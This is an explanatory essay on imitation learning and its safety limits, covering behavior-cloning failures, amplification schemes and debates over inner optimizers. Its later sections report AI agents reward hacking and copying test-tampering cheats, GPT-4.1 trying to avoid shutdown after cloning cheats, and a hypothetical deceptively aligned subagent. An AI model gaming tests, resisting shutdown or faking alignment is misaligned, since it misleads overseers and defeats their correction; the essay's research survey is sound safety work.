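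The drone results show how badly an imitator can do when it lacks its demonstrator's knowledge. All the teachers succeeded in more than 98 percent of flights, but a student trained by behavior cloning succeeded in 5 percent. The adapted teacher's student succeeded in 46 percent. Messikommer and colleagues got 38 percent without adapting the teacher, so most of the gain came from other changes, including a part of the network that teacher and student share. Their teacher learned by maximizing a reward, so it lacks the safety advantage Christiano wanted from a human Hugh.

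### Does imitation stop at the human level?

A machine that learns only by copying people can still outperform them, which *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey, describes as a common point of confusion. The machine can be faster and cheaper than the people it copies and never get tired. If it learned from many people, it can also make better decisions than any of them.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues demonstrated this with chess in *Transcendence* (2024). They trained small language models to predict the next move in games on the website Lichess between players below a chosen rating. The models received no ratings, rewards or rules. The model trained on players rated up to 1000 and the one trained on players rated up to 1300 both played at a level of about 1500.

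They did so only at low temperature. Temperature is a setting for how a model picks from its predictions. At a temperature of 1, the model plays each move as often as it predicts a person would. Near 0, it almost always plays the move it predicts is most likely. Suppose that in some position each player finds the best move 40 percent of the time and otherwise picks one of six bad moves at random. A model at temperature 1 will also find the best move 40 percent of the time. At temperature 0 it will always find it, because players choose the best move more often than any single mistake.

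Zhang and colleagues studied a setting where every demonstrator is equally likely to supply the answer to any question. They proved that a perfect imitator at temperature 1 cannot beat the best demonstrator in this setting, because its average score is the average of the demonstrators' scores. Lowering the temperature raised the 1000-rated model's chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, and by more than 5 in some positions. Much of the benefit thus came from avoiding blunders at important moments.

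A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did no better than those players. The researchers attribute this to the stronger players' moves varying less, which leaves fewer random errors for the vote to cancel. They also stress that removing errors isn't evidence that a model can devise solutions a human expert couldn't.

Lowering the temperature also affects safety, because it suppresses rare human faults and makes common ones more frequent. If one programmer in 100 would tamper with a failing test, a model that always takes the most common action never tampers. But if 60 in 100 would make the same careless patch, the model makes it every time.

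Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, looked for other ways an imitator can outperform its sources. They invented many facts about fictional entities, simulated experts who each knew some of them, and trained language models on what the experts wrote. The first experiment repeated the chess result. When each expert was right about only 20 percent of the facts but the experts made different mistakes, a model trained on the writing of 100 experts answered more than 80 percent of questions correctly.

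Voting fails when most people share a misconception. An imitator can still do well if people write mostly about what they know. Take a lawyer who is right about 90 percent of legal questions and 10 percent of questions about cryptography, and a cryptographer with the opposite record. On an even mix of questions, each is right half the time. If each writes nine-tenths of the text on their own subject, a model that copies the text at temperature 1 is right with probability

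0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

This doesn't contradict the earlier proof, because here the better-informed person is more likely to supply the answer. In the experiments, models came close to perfect accuracy even when each expert knew only 1 percent of the facts, provided there were enough experts and they kept to their subjects.

The hardest questions were ones no single expert could answer, because they required combining a fact known to one expert with a fact known to another. A model with 80,000 practice examples of combining facts got 34 percent of these right, compared with 20 percent for a simple shortcut. When it could write out the intermediate step, it got more than 60 percent right. Imitation can therefore exceed any one person by pooling what many people know, and drawing several outputs and keeping the best can do so too. Neither is the same as finding something like AlphaGo's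 move 37, and Abreu and colleagues note that their framework leaves out the discovery of new skills.

### Imitating a person who has AI help

Christiano proposed getting past the limit of human ability by making the demonstrator more capable. A person using AI tools can do things that no person can do alone, and a machine can learn to imitate the person and tools together.

*Learning Beyond What Humans Can Demonstrate* (Song, Mittal and Jain, 2026) describes three tasks that people operating a robot by remote control almost always fail: carrying a plate of loose tomatoes, standing a marker on end after passing it between grippers, and pouring wine into a glass. An AI coding agent wrote software that adjusts the operator's commands before they reach the robot, for example by limiting how far the plate can tilt. After each round, the agent revised its code using recordings of the attempts.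 The operators' success rate rose from 0–10 percent to 70–90 percent. Robots trained on the recordings succeeded 60–70 percent of the time, with the same software still adjusting their commands.

These robots learn the corrected commands, so their demonstrator is the operator plus the software. Song and colleagues also kept whichever version of the software produced the most successes. This means the demonstrator itself was selected slightly for outcomes, which comparing the robot with its demonstrator would not reveal. The selection is harmless with a plate of tomatoes, but imitation offers only as much protection as the demonstrator allows, and part of this demonstrator was chosen for its results.

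Christiano's more ambitious plan repeats the process. A model first learns to imitate a person answering questions. The person then answers harder questions by breaking them into parts and giving the parts to copies of the model, and a new model learns to imitate the person working with that help. Each round produces a more capable assistant for the next. Researchers call this imitative amplification. If the imitation were perfect, the final model would behave like HCH (short for "humans consulting HCH"), an enormous tree of people who each pass questions to the people below them.

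Another version is based on approval. The person uses the model's help to rate the next model's answers, and training maximizes the ratings. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) compares such schemes on safety and on whether they could keep up with less cautious rivals. Hubinger's argument for imitation is that we know perfect success would be a tree of people, and we can reason about people. Perfect success at approval would instead put a system that maximizes human ratings between every two levels of the tree, and people's approval is easy to game.

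Critics replied that a large group of people can do things that none of its members would choose. Yudkowsky's version of this objection compares the tree to a bureaucracy whose clerks each see one slip of paper. If nobody in it understands the plan it is carrying out, nobody's good intentions can influence that plan. Christiano answered that danger comes from particular kinds of optimization, and that the aim is to combine people without introducing any of those kinds. Their main disagreement is still whether difficult work can be divided that way, which Christiano proposed to settle by experiment.

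The size of the tree is also a problem. If each person consults ten others and the tree has six levels below the first person, it contains more than 1.1 million people. If each person makes one decision, and one decision in a million involves a serious lapse, about two answers in three would involve a lapse somewhere in the tree. The tree would have to be organized so that its members caught one another's mistakes.

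Christiano and Ought, a research organization working on the plan, moved to the approval version despite the argument for imitation. According to a participant in an email discussion with him, Christiano saw a big problem once the person with AI help became more capable than the model in training could ever be. Like the robot with the blocks, the model then can't do what its demonstrator does, and the closest copy may be useless unless somebody finds a sophisticated definition of "close". The participant suggested that the demonstrator could simplify its behavior by trial and error, as a teacher does for a child, but got no reply on that point.

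Recent work on language models shows that imitation can cause trouble even when the learner and the model it imitates are equally capable and differ only in what information they have. In a method called on-policy self-distillation, a model learns to imitate a copy of itself that has been shown the solution to a problem. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) reviews results in mathematics, where the method can match reinforcement learning while generating far less text. However, the learner may pick up shortcuts that depend on the solution, which it won't have later. Follow-up work found drops in accuracy of up to 17 percent in models that reason at length.

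The order of the KL divergence matters here, as it did with the blocks. Robert and Qader explain that KL(student ‖ teacher), the order that made the robot settle on failing, lets the student settle on just one of the teacher's behaviors. The method's inventors got their best results with the opposite order, but these benchmarks are noisy. Changing only the random seed can move the score on a 30-question math test by up to 15 points.

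There were also practical reasons for the switch. William Saunders, another researcher in the email discussion, thought the approval version made experiments with people easier to run. Hubinger notes that judging an answer is generally easier than producing one, so ratings may teach a model more efficiently than a simple measure of how far its answer is from the demonstrator's. Saunders leaned toward using imitation wherever possible and approval for tasks that need it. On tasks that use approval, the model again searches for whatever the overseer rates highest, and safety depends on how hard the overseer is to fool, even when AI helps the overseer judge.

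## How does behavior cloning fail?

Behavior cloning trains a machine only to predict recorded actions, and it can fail even when the machine can do everything its demonstrator does. The machine may drift into unfamiliar situations, respond to the wrong cues, make up facts, or faithfully copy a demonstrator who cheats. Some of these failures are incompetence, which tends to decrease as training improves. Others are closer to literal-minded goal satisfaction, and better training may not fix them.

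### Errors that build up

A program that learns to steer from recordings of a person driving is trained only on views from places where the person drove. If it drifts toward the edge of the road, the view no longer matches the recordings, so its next action is more likely to be wrong, and it drifts further. Researchers call this compounding error.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the damage can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose a task takes T steps, and the imitator makes a mistake with probability ε at each step as long as it stays in situations the demonstrator would reach. The chance that its first mistake comes at any particular step is then at most ε. In the worst case it never recovers, so every later step goes wrong too. A first mistake at step 1 costs T steps, one at step 2 costs T − 1, and so on:

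expected mistakes ≤ ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = ε × T(T + 1) / 2

The table shows the expected number of mistakes when ε is one in a thousand.

| Steps in the task | Imitator recovers at once | Imitator never recovers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 |

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, observed the problem in a kart-racing game whose track floats in space. A controller cloned from a person's steering kept falling off. More demonstrations did not help, because the person's laps were nearly all alike and never showed how to recover. In a Super Mario game, the demonstrator always jumped over obstacles from a distance. The clone often ended up right against an obstacle and stayed there.

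The remedy, DAgger, lets the learner drive while the expert labels each situation with the action they would have taken. After each round, the learner trains on all the data collected so far. After 15 rounds, the kart never fell off the track. With DAgger, mistakes grow only in proportion to T, the number of steps, provided the expert could recover from the learner's errors. But DAgger needs an expert who can label new situations throughout training, and the people who wrote a language model's pretraining text aren't available to do that.

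Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that ordinary cloning can often avoid the quadratic growth without an expert on call. Instead of counting mistakes step by step, they bound the chance that the imitator departs from the demonstrator anywhere in the task. A departure can cost at most R, the largest total reward available. For a demonstrator who always acts the same way in the same situation, they show that with probability at least 1 − δ,

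expected loss ≤ 8R × ln(2N / δ) / n

where n is the number of demonstrations and N is the number of candidate policies that training chooses among. The length of the task does not appear. If each step is worth up to one point, R equals T, and the loss grows in proportion to T instead of its square.

The result holds only if training raises the probability of the recorded actions, as pretraining does, and one of the candidate policies matches the demonstrator exactly. The policy must also use the same parameters at every step, or N will grow with the length of the task. If the demonstrator acts partly at random, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of that length. Text by many different writers is this kind of demonstration. In Foster and colleagues' experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make the imitator worse.

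The same formula gives a rough estimate of how many demonstrations a safety guarantee would take if the reward is 1 when no catastrophe occurs and 0 when one does. Even with only 1,000 candidate policies and 99 percent confidence, the formula requires about 98 million demonstrations to guarantee that the imitator adds less than one in a million to the demonstrator's risk. A real imitator may be much safer than the formula guarantees, but its developers would need other evidence of that.

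The condition that some candidate matches the demonstrator exactly is also hard to meet. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when none does. It compares the trained model's error with the best candidate's, measuring error as a squared distance between distributions over whole sequences. With any training method that adds up a loss token by token, the trained model's error can exceed the best candidate's by a factor proportional to the sequence's length.

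*Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of a model with one adjustable number. Almost all its training sequences are coin flips, but one in H consists entirely of ones, where H is the sequence length. Each of these rare sequences contains H predictable tokens, so their total influence on training does not shrink as H grows. Training settles on a number that fits the rare sequences but not the common ones.

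For a simple class of models, Jiang and colleagues found a fast algorithm that reduces the factor to the square root of the sequence length. For a sequence of 10,000 tokens, the factor would be 100 instead of 10,000, ignoring constants. They also proved, under a standard assumption about hard computing problems, that no fast algorithm restricted to the same class of models can do better in general.

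Imitation is harder for robots because their actions, such as steering angles, vary continuously. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that an imitator's error can then grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if the system damps small disturbances. Their result covers every method that learns only from demonstrations and produces a smooth, simple policy. In their simulations, robots did better when they committed to several actions at a time. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) recommends the same technique, along with demonstrations that explore a wider range of situations.

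In practice the problem can be milder than these worst cases. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) found that compounding errors played a significant role only with the smallest dataset, of 100 demonstrations. For language-model agents, *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, calls steady compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". Long runs tend either to go well or to go badly wrong, and researchers cannot yet predict what triggers the failures. Like the kart, these agents can be unable to recover from mistakes when their demonstrations contain none. In *RS-Claw-Evolution* (2026), agents trained only on error-free runs chose tools more accurately but did not get better at recovering from errors.

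Compounding error is incompetence rather than literal-minded goal satisfaction, since the kart gains nothing by falling off the track. It still weakens the case for imitation, because it leads the machine into situations where nobody has checked that it behaves like a person.

### Braking because the brake light is on

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, describe a network that learns to drive from video of the road and the dashboard. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. Because a driver who is braking usually keeps braking for a while, the light is an excellent predictor of the driver's next action. The network learns to brake when the light is on. When it drives by itself, the light stays off until it brakes, so it fails to brake for a pedestrian. A network that cannot see the dashboard has to rely on the pedestrian, and drives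 well.

The brake light is an illustration, but de Haan and colleagues also report measurements from an earlier experiment in which other researchers trained two networks to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Only one network received the car's recent path as input.

| | With the car's recent path | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting held-out demonstrations (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
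| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

The network with more information predicted the demonstrations better but drove worse, though the number of collisions varied widely between runs. De Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in Atari games when they displayed the player's previous move as a small number on the screen. In Pong, adding the number improved the network's predictions of the demonstrator but lowered its score. A developer who checks an imitator only against held-out recordings would choose the wrong network in both cases.

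To fix this, de Haan and colleagues train one network that can work with any subset of its inputs switched off, then look for the subset the demonstrator used. They can ask an expert about situations where different subsets lead to different actions, or run the network with different subsets and keep the one that earns the most reward. The second method brings back some selection for outcomes, but only among different ways of imitating the same person.

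Causal confusion was still unsolved in late 2026. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists driving programs that learned a stopped car stays stopped, and robots that tied their actions to the camera angle and ignored their instructions. Unless an expert is consulted during training, which is expensive, each case has needed its own fix.

During training, causal confusion looks a lot like specification gaming, because the network achieves its stated goal of predicting the driver's actions with a shortcut its designers did not want. Once the car is on the road, it drives badly, but it isn't pursuing that goal or any other. Its designers can discover the bad driving by letting it drive.

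### Taking one's own actions as evidence

A driver brakes because of a pedestrian, and braking turns on the brake light. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) treats the pedestrian as a hidden common cause, and uses the same idea to explain another failure, which arises when the demonstrator knows something the imitator doesn't.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) illustrates this failure with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model trained on recordings of the expert learns that the expert opens each box half the time and that the opened box always contains the prize. Both are correct as predictions about the expert.

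Now the model has to choose a box itself, with no information about where the prize is. It picks one at random, in line with its predictions. If it then treats this choice as though the expert had made it, it assigns probability 1 to the prize being in that box, when the real probability is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. To avoid it, the model must treat its own action as an intervention. The action is then not evidence of the facts that would have guided an expert, and the model updates only on what it finds in the box.

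The effect is easier to see over repeated choices. In another example, a player chooses among five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75 percent of the time and the others 25 percent. The expert plays the best machine 60 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent. Suppose the imitator tries machine 3 and wins nothing. It should become less confident in machine 3, because a loss is three times as likely on a bad machine as on the best one. But if it reads its own choice as the expert's, that choice is six times as likely if machine 3 is the best. Its odds on machine 3 are therefore multiplied by

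6 × 1/3 = 2

so each loss makes it more confident in the machine it is losing on. Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 rounds in which the imitator made this mistake. In two of them it settled mainly on a wrong machine. When it treated its actions as interventions, all three runs moved toward the best machine.

More recordings would not help, because the recordings don't show what the expert knew. Ortega and colleagues propose training in which the learner acts and the expert then reveals what they would have done, much as in DAgger. They expect the problem to be small when observations reveal the missing information. When a conversation doesn't reveal it, a chatbot might say that cheeseburgers are on the menu, accept a correction, and later repeat the claim because it appears in the chatbot's own earlier text.

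A language model's own earlier mistakes affect it in a similar way. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each with a number, and asked them to keep a running total as the words came up one at a time. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. Yet within 15 turns, even the best of these models, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its attempts.

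Sinha and colleagues then rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the totals was wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, and this was also true of larger models. The researchers suggest that a model trained to predict likely text predicts more mistakes after a text full of them. Models that reason at length before answering were not affected. Developers usually create such models by reward fine-tuning, so the models that avoided this failure were trained with more than imitation.

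The gap between what writers and models know also helps explain why language models make facts up. For example, the biographers of an obscure scientist may all know and state her birth year, while a model continuing such a biography may only be able to narrow it down to 40 equally likely years. The model's best prediction gives each year a probability of 1/40. When it generates text from this prediction, it states one year without hedging, as a biographer would, and is right one time in 40.

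Admitting ignorance would raise the model's training loss, because the biographers knew each person's year of birth and never wrote that it was unknown. If the model gave half its probability to "her year of birth is unknown", the probability of the true year would halve and the loss would rise by ln 2, about 0.69 nats per biography. Once the model has stated a year, it may also continue as if a well-informed person had written it, adding further details based on that year.

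The slot-machine player is incompetent: it misreads the evidence and loses money. Making up facts is closer to literal-minded goal satisfaction. The stated goal is to write what well-informed people would probably write, and a confident guess meets it as well as the model can, but readers wanted the truth or an admission that the writer doesn't know it. Unlike a reward maximizer, though, the model is not searching for falsehoods that people will believe.

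### Copying demonstrators who cheat

An imitator can also learn to game goals from demonstrators who do so. Taylor, Chua and colleagues tested this in *School of Reward Hacks* (2025). They collected more than a thousand examples of cheating on small, harmless tasks, such as writing a poem or a simple function. In each, a user explains how the work will be graded, and the response exploits the grading method instead of doing the task well. The researchers then used behavior cloning to train four language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1, to imitate these responses, with no reward for cheating.

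The models then cheated on new kinds of tasks. They tended to choose less knowledgeable graders, and when they could write their own reward function, they wrote one that gave them a high score. GPT-4.1 also misbehaved in ways unrelated to grading: it wrote fantasies about becoming a dictator, gave dangerous advice and tried to avoid being shut down. The researchers call this evidence preliminary because the tasks were simple and real models usually learn to cheat through rewards.

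GPT-4.1 learned this literal-minded goal satisfaction purely by imitation. This also weakens the claim that a copy never does anything its demonstrator wouldn't do. The examples contained no dictators or shutdowns, so GPT-4.1 had generalized to a wider pattern rather than repeating recorded behavior, and behavior cloning does not control which pattern a model finds.

Language models increasingly learn from text that other AI systems wrote. Sometimes this is deliberate. In *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026), agents learn to use websites by cloning a teacher model's responses, including its written reasoning. Ortega and colleagues warned in 2021 that retraining a model on web text containing its own output would only confirm its delusions. If reward-trained systems wrote some of the training text, the model learns to imitate maximizers as well as people.

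How much this matters depends on the context. Suppose AI agents wrote 20 percent of the coding records in a training set and tampered with failing tests half the time, while people did so once in 100 attempts. With no clue about the author, a perfect imitator would tamper with probability

0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.5 ≈ 0.11

Now suppose the record already shows the author tampering with one test. The probability that the author is an AI agent is then 0.1 / 0.108, or about 93 percent, and the chance that the imitator tampers next rises to about 46 percent. The imitator still matches its training data perfectly, and its chance of tampering rises because the earlier tampering makes it more likely that the author it should imitate is a cheater.

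In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) measured how current AI agents respond to a visible cheat. The 17 experiments used programming problems in which one test expects a wrong answer, so honest code always fails it. The instructions forbade special code for passing particular tests and told agents to report an impossible task. The agents ran on released models that had already been through reward training, and they read their teammates' code in a shared record. Unlike the models in *School of Reward Hacks*, they learned nothing permanently.

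Agents using OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7 percent of the time when they worked alone. In teams, 33 percent cheated in the first round, before the record contained any code to copy. Vaid traced most of this to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Once the record showed a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent of the agents who saw it cheated. The next table shows how cheating rose with the number of accepted cheats in the record.

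| Model | No cheats | One cheat | Three cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid cautions that the ranking of models may depend on the setting, since another study found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

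Rejecting cheats only partly stopped them from spreading. An AI reviewer approved just 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Copying fell from 96 to 68 percent when a line was added to say that an audit had reversed an acceptance. In networks of 256 agents with no acceptance labels, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

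Vaid offers two explanations. An accepted cheat may act as permission, which would explain why the label makes a difference. A cheat also shows agents a working method, which would explain why they copy rejected cheats. Neither explanation requires the agents to infer what kind of author they are imitating, so the results don't confirm the calculation above. Reward training may also have biased the agents toward passing tests, and the experiments cannot separate that effect from a habit of copying learned in pretraining. The setting was also narrow, since every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments.

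Cheating spread in a similar way, without anyone planting it, among a group of DeepMind agents working on mathematical proofs. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, one agent found that it could redefine the symbols in a theorem so that the statement became trivially true. The automatic checker accepted the result, and the system added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents looking for good techniques found the fraudulent proofs.

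The habit lasted in some of Vaid's tests and faded in others. On a second problem with an empty record, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation cheated again, compared with 32 percent of agents that had not seen one. The rate was 39 percent when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, so most of the effect disappeared without the conversation. Training on the records could make the habit permanent, though Vaid leaves open whether accepted cheats in a training set do lasting harm. *School of Reward Hacks* gives developers a reason to remove them before training, since about a thousand harmless examples of reward hacking changed how GPT-4.1 behaved in other settings.

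## Could an imitator come to pursue goals of its own?

People plan ahead when they save for a house or give up a chess piece to win a better one three moves later. A model can better predict what people will do next if it can work out what their plans aim to achieve, so training may build something like a planner inside the model. Researchers use the term inner optimization for cases where the trained model itself searches for actions that serve some goal. That goal may differ from the one the demonstrators had. The model could then satisfy it as literally as Bostrom's machine satisfied the goal of making people smile, even though its designers trained it only to copy people.

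### Why a superhuman planner might be simpler than a human one

David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, described this worry in a short post, *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019). If developers train a flexible model to copy human decisions, using a method that favors simple explanations, the model should learn a good approximation of the process behind those decisions, including planning. But it won't learn that process exactly. In Krueger's example, a person plans only a certain number of steps ahead, and the model learns the same planning without the limit. Such a planner would probably acquire instrumental goals, like money, influence and self-preservation, because these help with almost any other goal.

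Krueger was unsure how much this matters. He noted that developers could restrict the model to programs that can't plan, and that mistakes in copying a person might be fairly harmless. A commenter argued that a slightly wrong copy of a human planner would still be weak, cautious and lazy in the ways people are. Krueger replied that he was worried about superhuman planning, which is presumably simpler to describe than human planning. A program that plans as a person does has to account for things like boredom, office hours and fear of embarrassment, which a program that finds the best plan for a goal can leave out.

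The commenter answered that the evidence would soon rule out the superhuman planner. For example, suppose the learner gives each explanation a starting weight that halves with every extra bit needed to write it down. If a perfect planner takes 1,000 fewer bits to describe than a human-like one, it starts out 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times as plausible. Each recorded action that is twice as likely under the human-like explanation as under the perfect planner halves that lead. After 1,000 such actions the two are equally plausible, and after 1,100 the human-like explanation is 2¹⁰⁰ times as plausible. A language model's training text records vastly more than 1,100 decisions.

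An action that both explanations predict equally well leaves the lead unchanged. For example, a person who thinks a few years ahead and a planner with no time limit would both catch the early train to an important meeting. But the person might turn down overtime to see friends, while the planner would work the extra hours if the money could serve a larger plan. Such decisions are common, so the commenter's answer is strong against a planner with unlimited ambition. It is weaker against one that departs from human behavior only in situations missing from the data.

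Krueger called this a very good argument and was still deciding how decisive it was. He pictured neural networks learning through a series of sudden insights. A network might first learn to plan in general, and only later learn the human limits and shortcuts. In between, it would be a dangerous planner. During pretraining, however, the network only predicts recorded text, so a planner that appears and then disappears has no chance to act. The interval is dangerous only if somebody uses the network too early, or if the planner can survive the later corrections.

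### The argument from indistinguishability

In a November 2025 paper in *AI Magazine*, Cohen and Hutter defend imitation against this argument and five others. They first argue that no person has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people would accept human extinction if they did. An imitator that took control and then let humanity die out would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of anybody. An advanced imitator should copy people well, so it very likely won't do this. Cohen and Hutter conclude that anyone who claims otherwise should justify every step with great care.

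Nobody has taken over the world, but nobody has ever had the means, so history can't show whether people would decline the chance. An imitator might get the chance, since it can pool the knowledge of many people. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adds that it could search through options faster than a person, write its own tools and copy itself. The point about extinction is stronger, because even people who want power rarely want everyone dead, but it too is a guess about how people would behave in a position nobody has ever held.

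Cohen and Hutter call Krueger's worry the simplicity of optimality argument. As they lay it out, "achieve X optimally" is often a simpler idea than "achieve X as a person would". Some recorded human actions will look like the optimal pursuit of some X, so the imitator will pursue X optimally in similar situations. The optimal way to guarantee almost anything is to first take control of all available resources.

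Cohen and Hutter think the weakest step is the one from human records to optimal pursuit, because it relies on two different ideas of competence. The human actions that look optimal are careful work, such as agonizing for hours over the wording of a paper, but the behavior the imitator supposedly infers from them is taking over the world to make sure the paper is well written. Nobody has ever done that, so no record supports the inference. The imitator also has to explain all its data, and it is simpler to suppose that people always act like people than to suppose that they do so except in three special situations, where they act optimally.

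They also consider a version in which training settles on the wrong explanation because it closely resembles the right one. They expect an advanced learner to correct the small remaining error because that would improve its predictions. This argument holds only if the data include cases where the two explanations lead to different actions, so it doesn't cover a planner that departs from human behavior only in new situations.

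Chess provides a small test of Krueger's premise. A few lines of code can describe a perfect player that tries every possible continuation and picks the best, but describing the mistakes people make would take far more. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a network called Maia-3 on human games, and it correctly predicted 57.1 percent of people's moves. The same network design, trained on games that a chess engine played against itself, added more than 100 rating points to the engine Leela Chess Zero and helped it beat the usual champion, Stockfish, in tournaments. The training data determined whether the network played like a person or a strong engine. Chess is a favorable case for imitation, though, because the short program for perfect play would take impossibly long to run, so no network could have learned it in that form.

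An imitator can nevertheless encode information that its behavior doesn't reveal. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied Maia-2, an earlier network that predicts moves for a player of any given rating. They collected more than a million positions in which it predicts a blunder for weak players and the best move for strong ones. They trained simple classifiers to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a piece, in the network's internal activity. The classifiers were right about 96 percent of the time, whatever rating the network was imitating.

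Jiao and colleagues retrained only the final layer, which holds 8.2 percent of the network's parameters. The network then chose the best move in 82.8 percent of the positions at the lowest ratings, up from 14.4 percent. A small amount of further training thus produced stronger play, which the network had not drifted toward by itself. In this test, the best moves were ones the network already predicted for strong human players, so the experiment did not uncover superhuman skill.

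### Attention directors, demons and subroutines

Yudkowsky's attention director argument holds that a model must decide what to think about in order to predict well. The part of the model that makes these decisions has a goal, accurate prediction, and might realize that controlling humanity would help it predict. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part's choices have only ever affected the calculation it belongs to. An account of its effects that covers only that calculation is much simpler than one that includes planet Earth, and fits past experience just as well. The attention director would therefore have no reason to think it could influence the outside world.

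In Christiano's Cartesian demon argument, a good predictor considers many explanations of its data. In one of them, intelligent beings in another world are broadcasting the data, hoping that a predictor is simulating them. They would reproduce human behavior correctly until an important moment, then insert an error that serves their interests. Cohen and Hutter answer that these beings would have to pick our world at random from all the worlds worth exploiting, and that a simpler explanation draws directly from the same set of worlds and leaves out the beings. Christiano considers his argument only possibly correct.

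Yudkowsky also proposed the rational subroutine argument, which holds that a model that can simulate people reasoning about how to achieve their ends must itself contain that ability. He argues that this reasoning will lead to the conclusion that power over people serves almost any end. Cohen and Hutter say this confuses making a plan with carrying it out. If a model simulates a person planning how to manufacture computers by email, the planning routine produces a list of emails, but the argument gives no reason why the model would send them. Software now carries out many of the actions that language models propose, but an imitator's proposed actions are still predictions of what the person would do.

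### A planner that waits

The deceptive alignment argument comes from a 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues. Cohen and Hutter adapt it to imitators by imagining two networks that predict people equally well. One simulates what a person might do, and the other contains a planner, which they call a subagent, with its own goal. The subagent has worked out that it runs on a computer on Earth, that training will adjust its parameters if it predicts badly, and that its outputs will affect the world after training. It therefore imitates people during training so that its goal survives, and pursues that goal afterward. The commenter's answer to Krueger doesn't apply to the subagent, because its behavior matches all the data.

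Cohen and Hutter doubt that a subagent would form these beliefs. Training preserves the subagent only because it helps the network predict, and each prediction is a short calculation that ends before training next adjusts the network. The subagent needs to know how its choices affect that calculation, but it has no evidence that they affect anything else, or that it lives in a world that continues after the adjustment.

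This reply is less convincing for language models than for other imitators. Language models are trained on text that includes detailed descriptions of how companies train and use them, so a network that predicts such text well has probably learned the facts the subagent would need. The subagent would still have to apply those facts to itself, and Cohen and Hutter see no reason why doing so would improve its predictions.

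In their other reply, they accept the beliefs and ask how the subagent would protect itself. Some part of the network must work out what a person would do, and during training the subagent's only useful job is to let that answer through. "A rock could do that," they write. Training could improve the predictions by putting the subagent's parameters to better use, such as spotting exceptions, so it should gradually overwrite the subagent. The subagent could not prevent this by choosing its outputs cleverly, because it can only approve or spoil the answer, and that choice gives it almost no control over how training adjusts a large number of parameters.

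A subagent might try to preserve its ability to decide whether to imitate by sharing its parameters with the part that imitates people. Cohen and Hutter compare this to a network that identifies the subjects of pictures and the artists behind pieces of music. If training continues with pictures alone, the network gradually gets worse at music. Likewise, a subagent that always decides to imitate should gradually lose its ability to decide.

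Cohen and Hutter say that this argument isn't conclusive. It depends on how the network is built, and they put more trust in arguments that hold for any design. It also doesn't establish how quickly training would gradually remove the subagent, and a deceptive planner has to last only until training ends.

Hubinger and colleagues said only that deception might occur. Cohen and Hutter say that all the examples Hubinger and colleagues gave involved reinforcement learning, though Hubinger maintains that the point applies to every kind of machine learning. Hubinger also co-wrote *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which names limited ability rather than deception as the basic problem with imitation. Other defenders of imitation are less confident than Cohen and Hutter. *Simple argument that imitation learning is the easiest route to alignment*, an online post, concedes that it "really is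 hard" to train a faithful copy without producing an inner optimizer.

One way to guard against a hidden planner is to keep several explanations of the demonstrator and act only where they agree. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that deliberately underestimates the probability of every action and uses the remaining probability to ask the demonstrator for help. Suppose one plausible explanation gives a 99 percent chance that a programmer will correct the code and a 1 percent chance that they will tamper with the test, and another gives the reverse. An imitator that uses the lower figure for each action will correct the code 1 percent of the time, tamper with the test 1 percent of the time, and ask for help the other 98 percent.

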